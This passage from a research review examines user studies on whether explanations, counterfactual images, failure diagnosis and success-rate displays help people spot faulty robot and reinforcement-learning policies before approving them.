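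Participants first judged whether the plan was sound. If they suspected an error, they could ask why a particular robot was not doing a particular task. The software then worked out the alternative plan and compared it with the original in a few sentences that included the capabilities of the robots involved. A baseline version gave a table of time differences, or only a message that the alternative wouldn't run. Eleven people used each version.

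| | Sentences (CE-MRS) | Tables (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the plan correctly before any explanation | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Errors fixed | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary changes, on average | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Judged correctly at the end whether errors remained | 18.2% | 22.7% |

The sentences helped people fix more than twice as many errors, partly because they printed the faulty values. If an explanation lists an ambulance with a forklift, a participant who knows that ambulances have no forklift can correct the entry. Seeing the coffee robot's features next to the route that depends on them would help an owner in a similar way.

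The last row is much less encouraging. At least one error remained in 75% of the scenarios with the new explanations and in all of them with the baseline, so someone who always answered "errors remain" would have scored far above 20%. People apparently fixed a few errors, thought they had finished and declared the description correct. Schneider and colleagues conclude that neither kind of explanation helped people judge the whole plan.

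People judged an untouched plan at the start and their own repairs at the end, so the drop from about 70% to about 20% doesn't prove that explanations made them worse at judging. Answering "incorrect" every time would have scored 67% at the start. The study also had no group that tried to fix the errors without explanations, so it can't show how much either version helped compared with no explanations.

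### A flawed agent that looks normal

The strongest result in favour of a display comes from the video game Space Invaders. In an early experiment in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), people rated their own understanding of an agent before and after seeing an explanation. The follow-up, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson and colleagues, 2021), tested whether people could pick out a faulty agent.

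The researchers trained two agents, a normal one and one that could not see its own ship because the ship was masked on its screen. Both scored about the same. Participants watched each agent play a full game, then said which one had a malfunction and which object it could not see. They answered again after studying 20 explanations.

Each explanation was a *counterfactual state*, an altered picture of the game in which the agent would have chosen a different action. A generative model made the change as small as it could. For the coffee robot, the software might look for the smallest change to the camera image that would make the robot steer left. If the robot follows the edge of the table, the edge would move in the altered picture but the laptop would stay where it was. In the altered pictures for the flawed Space Invaders agent, the ship never moved.

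A comparison group saw real frames instead. For each situation, the software searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently.

| Share who picked the flawed agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures (30 people) | 57% | 90% |
| Most similar real frames (30 people) | 63% | 47% |

None of the people who saw generated pictures could identify the specific flaw beforehand, but 60% could afterwards. Some of the paper's statistics are wrong or contradictory. One passage reports that the real frames also helped significantly, but the paper's own figures show that they didn't. The main result is still significant in a stricter test that compares each person's two answers, with p ≈ 0.02 even on the least favourable assumption about who changed their answer. The comparison group went through the same steps without improving, so practice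 or a second look doesn't explain the gain.

The real frames failed because they often differed from the original in many ways at once. Some showed extra aliens, and some showed the flawed agent's ship in a new place, which hid the fault. The generated pictures looked less realistic, but their differences were easier to interpret.

People in this study noticed that something was missing, which people in the Pong study of critical states apparently did not. The procedure may explain the difference. After each picture, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to, and at the end the software showed them a chart of their answers for each agent. Several said the chart had influenced their decision. An owner who was asked twenty times to tick "table edge", "mug" or "laptop", and then saw that they had never ticked "laptop", would have a good chance of spotting the problem.

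The task was easier than an owner's in one important way, since participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty. They could succeed by noticing a difference between the agents, and nobody measured how often the pictures would make people reject a sound agent shown alone. The researchers chose this flaw after finding that people could spot several others just by watching. That makes it a good test of whether explanations add anything to watching, but it is only one flaw, and this kind of explanation reveals it particularly well. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports the same pattern with a newer picture generator, which also left the ship in place for the flawed agent and sometimes moved it for the normal one.

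### Explaining a failure that people have already seen

Finding the cause of a known failure differs from discovering that a policy is faulty. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, imagine an owner whose new robot crashes while fetching a glass mug because it has only seen ceramic and metal ones. The owner can't tell whether the glass, the coffee table or the mug's position caused the crash.

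Their software works in three steps:

1. The person shows the robot what it should have done.
2. The software changes one object or property after another in simulation, for example glass to ceramic, and looks for the smallest change that makes the robot act like the person.
3. The person watches the robot succeed in the changed scene and says whether that property ought to matter.

Twenty people tried this in two grid-like navigation tasks and with a simulated robot arm. They first named the cause after seeing only the failure, then answered again after seeing the successful run. They were significantly more accurate the second time in all three settings (p < 0.001). The gain was largest for the arm, where there were 29 shapes and 81 colours to consider. In a pilot with five people who saw only failures, nobody did better than chance.

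Some of this gain was almost guaranteed. The two runs differ only in the property that the software identifies as the cause of the error, so a person can find the answer by comparing them. An ideal demonstrator also supplied the correct behaviour, which a real owner would have had to provide. The more interesting result is that people could usually judge a difference against the task's requirements once the display had isolated it. When the task expressed a preference, for example by asking for the *blue* object, they recognised 79% of the time that a run with a red one didn't count as a success.

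The method starts with a failure the person has already noticed, so it can't help an owner who has seen only deliveries without failures. The 2021 work by Watkins and colleagues on explaining robot policies doesn't address this case, because it is about how well people understand a policy, not whether they would reject a faulty one.

### Success rates for large robot models

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how people understand performance information about robots that run on foundation models, which are large, general-purpose learned models that can attempt many tasks on request. Vision-language-action models are one kind. The researchers collected results and videos for 16 household tasks from published tests of three learned models, including the vision-language-action model OpenVLA. They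 showed this material to 112 people online and excluded 11 of them from the analysis.

Before each task, participants saw the request, a still picture and some combination of four pieces of information:

- the robot's estimate of how often it would succeed
- the robot's estimate of how it would most likely fail
- its success rate on a similar task
- how it had failed on a similar task

Participants rated the robot, watched a video of it succeeding or failing, and then rated whether they had been given enough information. The share of videos showing success matched the robot's actual success rate.

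All four kinds of information made people feel better informed, and most people said each was useful. Higher success rates also made people more comfortable with the robot and more willing to trust it, which is at least a step towards appropriate trust. But only the robot's estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions of whether it would succeed, and people given this estimate were right 61.9% of the time. The average success rate was about 66%, so predicting success every time would have been about as accurate or slightly more accurate.

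That comparison is a little harsh, because the researchers inferred yes-or-no predictions from how people rated their confidence in the robot. They counted agreement with a statement of confidence as a prediction of success, and a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. On the other hand, the "estimates" were the measured success rates, so they were more accurate than any estimate a robot could make for a new task.

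People also seemed to expect too much when the estimated success rate was fairly high. When participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged about 76%, so it would fail roughly one time in four. A description of a likely failure made people feel better informed but did not significantly improve their predictions. It may still help someone prepare, for example by standing ready to catch a vase, a benefit that prediction accuracy does not reflect.

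Fourteen people then watched a real robot arm put soup cans on a shelf, and most again rated every kind of information as useful. The arm ran a smaller learned policy, not a foundation model. Several of their concerns went beyond success rates, such as whether a dropped can would damage a tile floor. Similarly, a coffee robot that succeeds in 99% of deliveries might ruin a laptop in the other 1%, or just leave the mug in the wrong place.

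### Demonstrations compared with language

Few studies directly compare demonstrations with language, and none of those described here does so for finding faults in a policy before deployment. The most closely related results are mixed. Admoni and colleagues found that text was not significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS videos for recognising an agent. Merker and colleagues found that naming a neglected feature worked better than showing a rollout, but their robot always named the right feature.

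These two results are compatible. Naming a fault is quicker than showing it if the software can identify the fault. If it can't, a rollout may still show coffee above a keyboard, while a sentence from the same software would not mention the keyboard. Siu and colleagues suggest showing specifications together with example runs. This is sensible to try, but the experiment by Hurley and colleagues suggests that a few successful runs could reassure people about bad rules, so some examples would have to be failures.

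### Why people approve faulty policies

In several of these studies, people approved too readily. They accepted specifications that allowed the robot team to lose, and they judged a half-repaired plan correct. People who saw critical states were also more willing to leave both cars in control, including the worse one. The 2024 logic study is an exception, and the tasks were quite different, so these results don't establish that every display has this effect. Still, wrongly approving a robot's behavior is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting it, and a study that reports only accuracy or trust can easily miss a tendency to over-approve.

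One likely cause is that finding a good example is easier than proving that no bad one exists. Siu and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones. They propose asking people to choose the valid specification from several instead of approving a single one. Choosing between agents worked well in Space Invaders, but someone with only one coffee robot has no other robot to compare it with.

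A simpler change would be to ask people for a reason to reject the robot before asking them to approve it. This resembles the participant's strategy of imagining a robot that wants to get caught. Nobody has tested whether asking for a reason first would raise hits more than false alarms.

### Weaknesses in the experiments

Researchers plant faults because they need to know the right answer. But participants often know that a fault exists, as they did in the ASQ-IT and Space Invaders studies, whereas a robot's owner doesn't. Faults are also probably much more common in these experiments than in robots on sale. Suppose people using a display catch 90% of faulty policies and wrongly flag 10% of sound ones. If half the policies in an experiment are faulty, 90% of the policies they flag are faulty. If only 2% of the robots on sale are faulty, that falls to about 16%, and owners might soon stop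 taking their own doubts seriously.

Studies with crowd workers and students can show whether ordinary people understand a display. But these participants have little reason to care about a simulated car, and they usually judge it against a goal the researchers assigned. The coffee robot's owner has their own goals, including some they have never put into words. Owners might do worse than crowd workers at detecting errors, or they might do better because they know their own kitchens.

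Simple tasks keep experiments short, but fewer things can go wrong in them. In a grid world with static opponents, the robot can be caught or fail to arrive. A real robot arm can also grip too hard, spill something, block a door or do the right thing at the wrong time. People struggled even in the simple games, so they may well do worse with harder tasks, though familiar objects might make some faults more obvious.

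**Plain test results** are missing from most of the comparisons. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes how software can use signal temporal logic to score recorded runs of a robot arm. Among six policies, it showed that one was most likely never to make contact with the table and another was most likely to break a height requirement. A person can use that result without reading a formula. The equivalent for the coffee robot would be two lines:

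| Laptop's position | Deliveries that kept the mug clear of the laptop |
|---|---|
| Middle of the table | 50 of 50 |
| Right-hand edge | 0 of 50 |

Most owners would reject the robot after seeing this table. A display that takes ten minutes to study should help people detect errors better than the table does, or at least add something to it. The Pong study gave one group an overall win rate, but a single figure can't show where a policy fails. Somebody has to think of testing the right-hand edge before the table can include it, so the fairest way to judge a display is by whether it helps people find faults that an ordinary set of tests has missed.

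### What a convincing test would include

A better experiment would start with many policies for a real robot, preferably including vision-language-action models. Some would be sound, and others would have faults that arose naturally in training, such as following the edge of the table. The researchers would run each policy many times on the real robot to see what it does, and keep those results from the participants.

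The participants would be people who might own or supervise the robot. They would know what it is for, but not how many policies were faulty or what the faults looked like. Each would review several policies, one at a time, and decide whether to switch each robot on. Different groups would see the display, the plain test results, both, or a few ordinary rollouts, and every group would have the same amount of time. To make the stakes realistic, participants could lose more money for approving a faulty robot than for rejecting a sound one.

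The *Mirror Eyes* experiment (2025) used part of this design. People gave a robot instructions, watched it work and said "stop" if it made a mistake. Some runs contained no mistake, so the researchers could count both hits and false alarms. But participants judged the robot while it was already acting, and stopping it in time still depends on someone standing next to it.

The researchers would report hits and false alarms separately, along with how confident people were and whether they could say what was wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 50% to 70%, each group would have to make about 93 independent judgements of faulty policies. If one policy in five is faulty and each person reviews ten, that takes about 47 people per group, or nearly 190 for four groups. The study would need more people than this because one person's judgements tend to resemble each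 other. The sample would be slightly larger than those in most of the studies above, but an online experiment could recruit that many people if the researchers had already tested the robots.
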